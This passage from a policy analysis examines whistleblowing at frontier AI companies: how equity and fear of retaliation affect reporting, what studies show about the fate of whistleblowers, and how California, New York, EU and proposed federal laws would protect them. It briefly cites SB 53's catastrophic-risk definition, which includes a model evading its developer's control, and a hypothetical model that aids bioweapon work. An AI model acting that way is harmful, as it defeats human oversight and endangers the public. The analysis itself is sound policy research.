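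A researcher may also be unsure that they have seen a violation, or may expect nobody to act on the report. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, builds the second problem into a theoretical model of Britain's National Health Service. In this model, a person reports only if the chance that managers will accept the report is higher than:

(*P* + *c*) / (*B* + *P*)

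Here *B* is the benefit if managers accept the report, *P* is the punishment if they reject it, and *c* is the personal loss from reporting, whatever the outcome. If *B* is 10, *P* is 5 and *c* is 1, a person will report only if the chance of acceptance is above 40%. Removing the punishment lowers this threshold to 10%. But if rejection is certain, they will stay silent even without punishment, because they would still lose *c*.

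Ercole also suggests that managers might keep rejecting true reports because colleagues don't back them up. Colleagues who support a report expose their own conduct to investigation, so they may stay quiet even when they believe it. Protecting the original reporter does not remove this risk to colleagues, so it could lead to more reports without managers accepting more of them. Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who come forward.

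The gap between senior and junior staff may be narrower if junior staff are less sure of the violation and less confident that a report will lead to action. Suppose the senior researcher is 90% sure of the violation and thinks a true report has a 60% chance of leading to action. They would have to value a successful report at about $2.8 million to justify an expected loss of $1.5 million. The junior colleague, who is 50% sure and sees a 20% chance of action, would have to value it at about $1.4 million. The senior researcher would still have to value a successful report more highly, but by a factor of two instead of ten.

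### Risk aversion and existing wealth

The $1.5 million expected loss is an average. The senior researcher has a 50% chance of losing nothing, a 45% chance of losing $2.6 million and a 5% chance of losing $6.6 million. Most people dislike this kind of uncertainty, so the threat probably deters researchers more than a certain loss of $1.5 million would.

How heavily the possible loss weighs on a researcher depends on what else they own. Economists often assume that an extra dollar matters less to people who have more money. In one common version, its value is inversely proportional to total wealth. On that assumption, the gamble weighs nearly five times as heavily on someone whose only wealth is $10 million in equity as on someone who also has $30 million from earlier share sales. With the same conviction, the richer person can give up more money, which in the model means a higher *M*.

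Many staff at frontier developers are now in a position like this, at least on paper. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held a combined $232 billion in equity, an average of about $44 million each (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). Estimates of how that equity is spread vary widely. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that about 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each (Mint, *Anthropic IPO windfall*). The research firm Sacra estimated that a similar number of current and former staff could hold at least $1 million in vested equity (The Business Times, *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*).

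Wealth gives people this freedom only once they can spend it. Anthropic's staff could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell up to another 35% after the company's first quarterly results. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that most will then have to schedule sales in advance, many with a 60-day wait. Many also still have a lot to lose, since about $46 billion of the $119 billion in paper gains on Anthropic's stock options had not yet vested at the end of September.

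As at OpenAI, wealth at Anthropic depends partly on when people joined. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said in the Reuters article carried by The Business Times that junior staff who joined early should do better than people who took very senior roles just before the listing. But people with that much money can also afford to resign quietly, without telling the regulator anything.

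## What the evidence shows about fear, equity and silence

Nobody appears to have measured how many people at AI companies have noticed a violation and said nothing. Most of the evidence on fear comes from ordinary workplaces, where economists have studied how complaints change when losing a job becomes less costly. The evidence on equity comes mainly from companies that shareholders accused of misreporting their results. How much of this evidence applies to senior AI researchers depends on whom the studies covered and what they measured.

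### When losing a job costs less

Increases in unemployment benefits are useful for studying the fear of dismissal because they make losing a job less costly but have no obvious effect on how dangerous a workplace is. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) looked at large increases and found that employees then filed more safety complaints with the regulator. Recorded violations and penalties also rose, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were justified.

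*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, in its working-paper version, estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. The regulator would receive 1,369 complaints for every 1,000 it receives now, which implies that the fear of losing a job suppresses about 27% of the complaints workers would make if their jobs were safe. The figure is an extrapolation, because higher unemployment benefits only soften a dismissal and no real law prevents every dismissal.

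Dahl and Knepper's study of North Carolina, which cut its benefits rather than raising them, supports the same conclusion. The two studies seem to differ on which complaints fear suppresses. Dahl and Knepper inferred that the cut mainly silenced workers with weaker cases, while Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that additional complaints exposed real violations. Both could be right, since a complaint can be true even with less evidence than most.

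As with the North Carolina result, the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to senior AI researchers. The studies don't show how people would respond if they had millions of dollars at stake, or if they could find another job in a month.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos also found that the effect was concentrated in companies with weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation was more likely. If the same is true of AI companies, a law would most help staff at the companies that handle concerns worst, and an industry-wide average would understate how much it helps them.

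A ban on retaliation may achieve little if the penalties for breaking it are weak. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found that statutes against retaliatory firing improved workplace safety, but only when employers faced strong enough penalties. Even workers with secure jobs need to know that they can report and believe that someone will act. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025), which examines announcements by the US workplace safety regulator, notes that employees are often unaware of reporting programmes or doubt that regulators will investigate.

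### Whether equity keeps people quiet

The best-known study of equity and whistleblowing is about stock options. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance, called the strike price. It gains value as the share price rises and expires worthless if the share price is below the strike price. Companies that misreport their results usually overstate them, which keeps the share price higher, so employees with options benefit while the misreporting continues.

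*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines 663 companies that shareholders had sued for misreporting. During the violations, companies where no employee blew the whistle granted rank-and-file staff options over an average of 2.44% of their shares, compared with 1.37% at companies where an employee did. The accused companies as a whole also granted about 50% more options than comparable companies. The paper concludes that companies use options to discourage employees from reporting.

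An employee with options loses money when a violation becomes public and the share price falls, regardless of who reported it or how the company treats the employee. This loss is separate from retaliation, so a law that restored every share lost to retaliation would not make up for it.

The study compares companies, so it can't show that options caused anyone's silence. Sloan, an accounting researcher, argued in a *Discussion of* the paper (2016) that its evidence was "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" and that further research was needed to rule out other explanations. Employee optimism is one possible explanation. Other research suggests that companies pay staff in options when the staff are too optimistic about the company's value. Inflated results could make employees more optimistic, and optimistic employees may be slower to suspect fraud. The companies would then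 grant more options and have fewer whistleblowers even if nobody was keeping quiet for money.

The sums also seem too small to silence anyone. Suppose a company is worth $1 billion and has 2,000 staff. The gap between 2.44% and 1.37% of its shares is $10.7 million, or $5,350 per employee. If a scandal cut the share price by 10%, the average employee would lose at most $535 on the extra options. Staff also hold options from earlier years. Posner's (2016) summary of the study puts these holdings at 3.47% of shares at companies that had a whistleblower. In the example, that is about $17,000 of shares per employee, who would lose at most about $1,700 from the same fall.

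At an AI company the sums can be thousands of times larger. Anthropic's employees held an average of about $44 million each in shares when the company listed, so a 10% fall would cost the average employee $4.4 million. The mechanism that Call and colleagues describe may therefore be much stronger at AI companies than at the ones they studied, but nobody has tested this.

Experiments can separate the effects of different kinds of equity because researchers assign the terms. Their results suggest that people's willingness to report depends on the kind of equity they hold, not only on how much they hold. *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, reports that an experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) found that people with unrestricted stock were less likely to blow the whistle than people with restricted stock, which they can't sell yet. One possible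 reason is that people who can't sell for years would rather stop a fraud before it ruins the company.

Scheetz and colleagues ran an experiment with 211 participants. They varied whether a participant's options would vest soon or much later, and whether the share price was above or below the strike price. Among people whose options would vest soon, those with valuable options were more willing to report than those with worthless ones. Among people whose options would vest much later, those with worthless options were more willing to report.

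The researchers suggest that people with valuable options about to vest see clearly what they could lose if the fraud continues, while people with little at stake find it easier to think about what is right. But half of the participants who held stock options said they would sell their stock if they discovered a fraud and had the chance, so some may have been willing to report because they expected to sell first, which would usually be illegal.

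These results come from a draft under substantial revision, and they concern what people say they would do in a hypothetical situation. The experiment varied the value and timing of the options but not the risk that an employer would take them away, which is the threat that matters most for unvested equity at an AI company. Still, the experiment suggests that equity could sometimes encourage a report, especially an internal one that might fix the problem before outsiders learn of it. A researcher who expects to hold shares for years has a reason to want the company to avoid a disaster.

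### What happens to people who report

Researchers know more about what happens to whistleblowers than about what stops other people from reporting. The largest study here, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), used court documents, online professional profiles and public records to follow people who had sued under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. This US law lets private individuals sue companies for defrauding the government and keep part of any money recovered, usually 15 to 30%. More than half of the lawsuits in the study concerned health programmes.

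Dey and colleagues counted retaliation among 897 employees who had raised the problem inside the company before suing. Of these, 505 (about 56%) said the company had fired them, 219 described harassment, 135 described threats, and 275 (about 31%) reported no retaliation. The paper gives the rate of firing as 37% because it divides by the 1,355 responses rather than the number of employees, some of whom gave several responses.

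These figures come from the employees' own allegations, and fewer than 30% of the lawsuits ended in a settlement. They probably overstate the risk for the average employee who reports a violation, because employees who lost their jobs had more reason to sue, and less to lose, than those whose companies listened and fixed the problem.

Many of the whistleblowers recovered professionally. Dey and colleagues found online profiles for 89 who had worked at listed companies. On average they were out of work for 1.1 years, about twice the six months assumed in the worked example above. The next job was as good as the old one or better for 52% and worse for 10%. Another 21% became self-employed, which could mean that they had found something better or that no company would hire them. About a third changed industry, which might be a much larger loss for someone who has spent ten years learning to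 train AI models than for an accountant.

Their incomes seem to have fallen and stayed lower. Dey and colleagues matched 86 of the whistleblowers with people who had held similar jobs at the same companies. The whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3 to 8.6% lower over the following one, five and ten years, or roughly $5,500 to $6,500 a year. However, the study used the median income of each person's neighbourhood as a proxy for their actual income. This measure would miss the loss of a large equity grant unless the person moved to a cheaper area because of it.

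The study also tested the effect of larger expected rewards for whistleblowers. Three appeals court decisions increased the likely rewards in some parts of the country but not in others. Courts in the affected areas then received 6.9% more lawsuits, although this estimate is only weakly significant. The government investigated these cases for 36.5% longer, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by 3 percentage points, which suggests that the extra cases were not weak. Employees were also no less likely to raise the problem inside the company first.

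Dey and colleagues put the expected reward at about $140,000, based on an 18.5% chance of a settlement, an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20% share for the whistleblower. That would make up for the average whistleblower's drop in income for about 20 years, but it is less than a tenth of the $1.5 million expected loss in the worked example. The average successful whistleblower also waited four years for the money. Dey and colleagues say such a reward may be too small to persuade upper management to sue.

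Beri and Baker also looked at careers in their sample of 30 well-known cases, which had a retaliation rate of 57 to 67%. Whistleblowing harmed the person's career in 43 to 57% of the cases, helped it in 17 to 30% and made little difference in the rest. The lower figure in each range counts only the clear cases, and the higher one adds all those where the sources were unclear about what had happened.

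The 30 cases were a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. Random sampling can't correct for how cases got onto the lists. A dramatic dismissal makes a better news story than a report that a company dealt with quietly, so famous cases may involve more retaliation than usual. Only 13% of the people in the sample sought anonymity, probably because those who seek it are less likely to become well known.

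Beri and Baker point out that all 30 also got their information to someone who could act on it. The 30 therefore don't include people who never reported or people whose employers frightened them into giving up. Omitting the second group could make retaliation look less common or less effective than it is.

Other studies have found even higher rates. Dey and colleagues cite one in which 82% of 17 employees who exposed corporate fraud lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. They also cite reviews of complaints by two whistleblower support groups, in which more than 90% of complainants reported reprisals or threats. People generally turn to such groups because they are in trouble, so one would expect a high figure.

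The 50% chance of retaliation in the worked example is therefore within the range of the evidence for people who report openly and end up in a serious dispute. It is probably too high for people who raise a concern with their manager, a much larger group for which no study gives a rate.

### What AI insiders say and do

Some AI insiders seem to expect quieter punishment than dismissal. In AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, which urges companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one insider said that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another did not know their company's whistleblowing procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. The document does not give the number of people interviewed or their seniority, and AIWI may have picked the remarks that best supported its campaign.

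If this expectation is common, the worked example leaves out much of what researchers fear. A company could give a researcher a poor review, move them off an important project or award them less equity the following year. A researcher could keep their job but see their annual grant fall from $1.5 million to $1 million, and it may be very hard for them to prove why.

*AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports similar findings from University of Manchester interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, chipmaking and research. The engineers could readily identify risks in the systems they built, but many felt unable to implement the safeguards they wanted. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the research, described workplaces where "raising concerns costs you professionally". The interviews covered a much broader group than frontier developers, and mostly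 concerned ethical problems that may not be illegal.

Worry about safety is not rare at the leading AI companies. In March 2024, Perrigo's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* described a government-commissioned report that found significant concern among their staff. But someone can worry about a company's direction without having seen a violation, so the finding doesn't show how many violations go unreported.

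A current survey could provide better numbers. AIWI and Coventry University are asking staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta whether they know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up and which channels they would use. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet. Participation is voluntary, and respondents can skip any question, including the one about where they work. The survey could still test the claim about senior staff if enough people state their seniority and roughly how much unvested equity they hold.

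Until then, the clearest evidence about AI insiders is what they have done. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* counts 16 anonymous disclosures about AI safety between March 2025 and February 2026, more than all the named cases it has documented over nearly a decade. Some people at AI companies therefore do speak out, though many of them do so anonymously. The comparison depends on which cases AIWI selected, since it reviewed more than 70 and published 22. Some of the anonymous sources were also far from senior. In one case, more than 30 current and former workers who labelled data for xAI described how its Grok model had produced child sexual abuse material.

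Six of the eight former employees who signed the Right to Warn letter gave their names, but only one of the five current employees, who still had jobs to lose, did so. If the seven named signatories had been chosen at random from the 13, a split at least this uneven would happen about 9% of the time. Fear of retaliation would produce a difference in this direction, but the sample is tiny. Current employees may also have stayed anonymous to avoid awkwardness with colleagues, or because they thought they could do more good inside the company by keeping a low profile.

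The signatories' later jobs, listed earlier, look encouraging, but most signatories had less to lose than a current employee. AIWI notes that Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI in 2021, three years before the letter, and that William Saunders left in February 2024, so neither risked a job at OpenAI by signing. Saunders went further than most by testifying to the US Senate in September 2024 that AI companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe. He now works at Anthropic, so even very public criticism of the industry did not prevent him from working in it. But Anthropic presents itself as focused on safety and may value critics like him more than its rivals do.

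Outcomes varied more in AIWI's 2026 review of six named cases from AI and large technology companies. Three people had founded organisations, and one still worked for the company they had criticised. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed. AIWI says Google pushed out the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru after executives blocked the publication of her research. Google said at the time that it had accepted her resignation. AIWI based the review on public sources and did not ask the companies for their accounts.

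### Whether seniority makes a difference

Gitau and colleagues claim that senior staff see more, that they have more to lose, and that the prospect of losing it keeps them silent. The evidence is strongest for the second claim, at least for equity. Pay figures and vesting schedules show directly that people with larger grants have more to forfeit, so this claim doesn't depend on comparisons with other industries.

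Whether senior staff also suffer more in their later careers is much less clear. Dey and colleagues found that retaliation did not vary much with rank, which supports giving both colleagues in the worked example the same chance of it. But the results for careers and income by rank rest on only six people in upper management:

| Rank | Next job as good or better | Next job worse | Became self-employed | Neighbourhood income over five years, compared with matched colleagues |
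|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank and file (51 people) | 62% | 10% | 20% | About 8% lower |
| Middle management (26 people) | 57% | 8% | 23% | About 9% lower |
| Upper management (6 people) | 0% | 33% | 50% | About 14% higher |

The six upper managers had no gap in employment on average, but none moved to a job as good as the one they had left. Their apparent gain in income may only reflect where a few of them lived. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos wrote in their summary, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, that middle managers did not appear to incur substantial costs, but their accepted paper shows middle managers losing about as much income as rank-and-file staff.

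The evidence that senior staff see more is mixed. Executives made up at least a third of Beri and Baker's sample, but only 4% of the employee whistleblowers in the False Claims Act data were upper managers, and 59% were rank-and-file staff. Upper managers' lawsuits settled somewhat more often than those of the rank and file (33% against 25%), which might mean that the managers had better information. At listed companies, however, upper managers' lawsuits settled less often (17% against 24%). For AI companies, the developers' own documents are better evidence, and they tie access more to a person's duties than to rank.

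The claim that the prospect of loss silences senior AI researchers in particular is an inference from other industries. The benefit studies make it likely that fear of losing a job deters some people from reporting, but they cover ordinary workers. The low share of upper managers among False Claims Act whistleblowers doesn't support the claim either, because companies have few upper managers and nobody knows how many of them noticed a fraud.

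Seniority might even encourage reporting. In Scheetz and colleagues' experiment, more experienced participants were more willing to blow the whistle, perhaps because experience brings more power to act. The Manchester engineers often lacked the authority to act on their concerns, a problem that probably affects junior staff more.

Share sales offer a way to test whether unsold equity keeps people silent. If it does, reports should become more common after a tender offer or the end of a lock-up, when staff have sold some of their shares. The increase should be largest among those who sold the most. A regulator could check this if it recorded when each report arrived, along with the reporter's seniority and approximate holdings. It would need many reports and would have to allow for the extra scrutiny that a stock market listing brings.

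## Deciding which reports and which people the law protects

A ban on retaliation helps researchers only if it covers them, what they reported and whom they told. The United States has no general federal law protecting private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has protected workers in particular industries, such as railways and food processing, but other private-sector workers depend mainly on state law, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

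Suppose that in an internal test, a new model gave novices real help with making a biological weapon. The developer must send California a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, and a senior researcher finds that the summary omits the result. The researcher could tell their manager, a government agency or a journalist.

### California

California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees in every industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of federal, state or local law. They can report it to a government agency, their manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The protection applies even if reporting problems is part of their job. Without that rule, a company could argue that a safety researcher who reported a violation was only doing their job and so wasn't protected. The section also covers people who refuse to take part in a violation,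 such as someone whose manager tells them to delete a result from a summary.

The misleading summary would probably break SB 53, so section 1102.5 would probably protect the researcher. SB 53 makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and the company might say that its staff thought the test was unreliable. The researcher wouldn't have to disprove that, because they would only need reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law.

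The researcher's position is weaker if the company reports the result honestly but releases the model anyway with poor safeguards. The release could be very dangerous without being illegal, and section 1102.5 does not cover reports of danger alone. LawAI considers this the most important gap in the statute.

SB 53 partly fills the gap with its own whistleblower section, which protects two kinds of report. An employee can report that a developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

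- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

This list omits some serious dangers. LawAI gives the example of a model that provides extremely effective guidance on making conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. LawAI was writing about an earlier draft of SB 53, which required a risk to more than 100 people, but the final list would still omit this example.

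The earlier draft also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, which LawAI called close to ideal. The final act covers only employees with the safety duties described earlier. The senior researcher in the example probably qualifies if they work on safety testing. If they work on an unrelated product and came across the result by chance, they could still report the misleading summary under section 1102.5, but SB 53 would not protect them for reporting a danger that broke no law.

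SB 53's section also covers fewer recipients. Outside the company, it protects reports only to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority, not to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries. Section 1102.5 protects employees who report a violation to that office, because it covers reports to any government agency, but employees who report a danger that breaks no law may not be protected.

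### New York and Illinois

New York Labor Law section 740 protects reports of dangers even when no law is broken, and it has no equivalent of SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. Since 2022 it has covered anyone who reasonably believes that their employer is breaking the law or that its activities pose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This includes former employees and individual contractors, whatever their duties.

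Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of legal violations, and they describe New York as the exception. Illinois is another exception. LawAI notes that the state's general whistleblower statute covers reports based on a good-faith belief that the employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety".

A New York employee must make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body. The law waives this step when, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, the employee reasonably believes that a supervisor would destroy evidence, or the supervisor already knows and will not act. A researcher whose own manager approved the misleading summary could probably rely on the last exception, but they would have to judge correctly that it applies before making the report.

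Both states have also passed laws aimed at frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, appears to contain no employee protections, and it is less clear whether Illinois's SB 315 has any. Such a gap matters less there than it would in California, because both states' general whistleblower laws cover reports that a company has broken either act, as well as reports of dangers that break no law. But most people who build frontier models work in California, where a product researcher may have less protection for warning about a lawful danger than a colleague doing the same job in New York.

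### The European Union

Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can fine a developer that supplies incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. If the company left the test result out of such a response, an employee in one of its EU offices could report the omission to the authorities.

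Releasing the model with poor safeguards might also be a breach, because the AI Act requires developers to reduce these risks. The directive covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as well as plainly unlawful conduct, so it could protect a researcher who reports that a company followed the wording of a requirement but evaded its point. It does not separately protect reports of dangers outside the areas of EU law that it lists.

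The directive covers far more people than California's laws. It protects shareholders, board members, volunteers, job applicants and people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues who could suffer retaliation and organisations that the reporter works for. An AI developer could therefore be breaking the rules if it cut off a testing organisation in retaliation for one tester's report. Procedures differ between member states because each has written the directive into its own law. A researcher employed in California probably could not use the directive against a US employer.

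### What the AWPA would cover

The AWPA would apply across the United States. Under the definitions in the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a person could report any of three problems if they reasonably believed that it existed:

- a violation of federal law related to AI, or committed while developing, deploying or using it;
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
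- an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a security lapse that could allow someone to steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art.

Reports of security lapses qualify for protection most easily. The lapse only has to make theft possible, so the employee doesn't have to show that it broke a law, would cause any particular harm or was left unaddressed by the company. A researcher who reported that a model's weights were poorly guarded would have firmer protection than one who reported that the same model could help someone make a biological weapon.

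The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as almost any business that pays someone for work, so it isn't limited to AI developers. It could protect a hospital employee who reported that a diagnostic system broke federal law. It also forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which might help former staff if a company excluded them from a share sale.

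People could report to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or a member or committee of Congress. Within the company, they could report to a supervisor or anyone working for the employer who they reasonably believed had the authority to investigate or act. It is unclear whether an outside board member counts as working for the employer.

The AWPA's list of protected recipients does not include journalists, the public, or companies that the danger threatens. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the breakout in the Hugging Face incident described earlier and called Hugging Face with a warning, the AWPA would not have protected the employee for that call, even though calling might have been the quickest way to prevent the intrusion.

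### Objections to the bill's wording

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that no similar law has this requirement and that courts would need years to settle what it means. The employee would have to address both whether the danger existed and whether the company's response was good enough. An employer could point to any response, however superficial, and argue that the report was unprotected.

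They overstate the burden somewhat when they write that a whistleblower would have to establish both points. The bill protects people who reasonably believe a violation has occurred, so an employee could be wrong about the company's response and still be protected. But the employee would need some basis for that belief, and companies often keep decisions about safeguards within a small group. An evaluator who knows that a model failed a test may not know what the leadership did next.

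Early warnings may be the bigger problem. If an employee discovers a danger on Monday and tells their manager on Tuesday, the company hasn't had a chance to respond, so it may not yet have failed to report anything. If it fired the employee on Wednesday, it could argue that the bill didn't apply. Early warnings are probably the reports that the company and the public should most want, because there is still time to fix the danger.

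Deleting the phrase seems right, because losing protection for an early warning could mean that nobody hears about a serious danger, while an unnecessary complaint only takes up an official's time. There is some reason to keep the phrase, since every frontier model carries some risks that its developer knows about and manages, and Congress might not want to invite a federal complaint about each of them. But the word "substantial" would still exclude minor risks.

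Gitau and colleagues also object that the bill covers only violations of federal law. The main rules for frontier developers are state laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill to violations of state laws that relate to AI, and adding state regulators and attorneys general to the list of those who can receive reports. The second change might only be a clarification, since the bill already refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without the word "federal".

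The two amendments solve different problems, as the misleading summary shows. Suppose the company responded to the test result by adding strong safeguards, but left the result out of the summary to avoid bad publicity. The model might no longer pose a substantial danger, in which case deleting "failure to appropriately respond" would not help the researcher. The company would still have misled the state, and only the amendment on state law would make the AWPA protect the researcher for reporting it.

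An existing federal law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, might protect the researcher if the company is publicly listed, as Anthropic and SpaceX now are. The Act protects employees who report shareholder fraud, so the researcher could use it if they reasonably believed that the company had also misled investors about the result. But the dispute would then be about what investors would have considered important, rather than about the danger of the weapon.

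Companies also make promises that no law requires them to keep. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, wants the bill to cover breaches of a company's own safety protocols, and gives OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni as an example. Employees can recognise such breaches more easily than a "substantial and specific danger". But companies with detailed protocols would face more complaints than companies with vague ones, so companies would have a reason to write less down. Covering only protocols that a company has published or cited to a regulator would reduce this problem, though it might lead companies to publish less.

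The AWPA as introduced also omits two protections that Gitau and colleagues want, one for people who help a colleague make a report and one for people who refuse an order they reasonably believe is unlawful. Someone who refused to remove the test result from the summary, but did not report the order, might have no claim under the bill. In California, section 1102.5 already protects that refusal.

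### Outside evaluators

The AWPA would protect outside evaluators from their own employer, but they do not work for the developer whose model they test, or have a contract with it, unless it pays them directly. If the developer revoked their access for telling a regulator about a hidden result, the bill would probably not help them.

Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone whom a developer has given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. They would apply the ban on retaliation to any entity that can influence the person's work through a written contract. They would also let evaluators go straight to federal court if a complaint to the Labor Department was not suitable.

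Congress has made this kind of correction before. Courts read the original whistleblower section of Sarbanes-Oxley to cover only a listed company's direct employees. The senators who wrote it, Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, complained that the Labor Department's narrow readings had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress added subsidiaries and affiliates in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that the section also covered employees of contractors. Grassley is now the lead sponsor of the AWPA.

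The proposed wording may be too broad. A business customer trying an unreleased model also has access to a non-public system under a written agreement, so the change could cover thousands of people with no role in safety testing. The phrase "related safety-relevant information" is even broader. A definition limited to people given access in order to test, audit or advise on safety would still cover the witnesses Gitau and colleagues are worried about.

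Developers also need to be free to choose their testers. A testing organisation could lose its next contract because its work was poor, because another organisation knew more about biology, or because one of its staff had spoken to a regulator. The law would have to distinguish between these reasons without giving evaluators a permanent right to access. Ending access in the middle of an agreed project, shortly after a report, is much stronger evidence of retaliation than declining to start a new project. The EU directive treats ending a contract early as a possible form of retaliation, and Congress could copy that.

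### The case under each law

The table assumes that the researcher is an employee in a place where the law applies, reasonably believes what they report, and tells a permitted recipient. For the EU, it also assumes that the company left the result out of information the European Commission had requested.

| Law or bill | The company leaves the result out | The company reports it but releases the model with poor safeguards |
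|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Protected | Protected only if the release breaks a law |
| California SB 53 | Protected if their job covers serious safety risks | The same, and only if the danger meets the catastrophic-risk test |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Protected | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific |
| EU directive and AI Act | Protected | Protected if the release breaches the AI Act or defeats its purpose |
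| AWPA as introduced | Unprotected if the company has otherwise dealt with the danger | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific |
| FRONTIER Act | No protection of its own | No protection of its own |

The AWPA would help most when people report dangers that break no law, especially Californians who are not on a safety team. It would help least when a developer had broken a state reporting law but had the danger under control.

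### Where the federal bills stand

The AWPA has not become law. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in May 2025. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which went to the Committee on Education and Workforce.

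In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote because Congress treats the defense bill as must-pass. They praised the amendment for covering contractors as well as employees, although the AWPA as introduced already covered independent contractors.

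In late September, Grassley tried a faster route by asking the Senate to pass the AWPA by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

The defense bill remains the nearest opportunity. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Leaders of the two chambers then negotiated a combined text. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on 4 December that the leaders had agreed to include three measures on chip exports and could release the package within days. It is uncertain whether the package includes the whistleblower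 amendment until they release it.

If it is not, the sponsors have little time left. A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 with Democratic majorities in both chambers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and bills that have not passed by then lapse. The AWPA has sponsors from both parties, including the Democrats Coons and Amy Klobuchar, so someone may well reintroduce it.

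Obernolte has also worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader set of AI rules. Their discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, included whistleblower protections for employees and independent contractors. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that these covered only violations of federal law or regulations "related to the development, deployment, or operation of artificial intelligence". They were therefore narrower than the AWPA's protections and would not have covered warnings about lawful dangers.

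On 23 July they introduced the draft's safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, without whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, calls the omission odd because the bill would let any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially to the Commerce Department. It argues that an employee could use this channel but "just can't keep their job afterward".

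California's section 1102.5 covers violations of federal law, so it would protect an employee there who told the Commerce Department that a developer had broken the FRONTIER Act. The commentary is therefore too pessimistic about California, but an employee in a state with weaker protections could be in the position it describes.

Committee politics may explain why the FRONTIER Act omits employment protections. The act went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, while Obernolte's whistleblower bill is with the Committee on Education and Workforce. Adding the protections might have sent the act to a second committee and slowed it down. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December.

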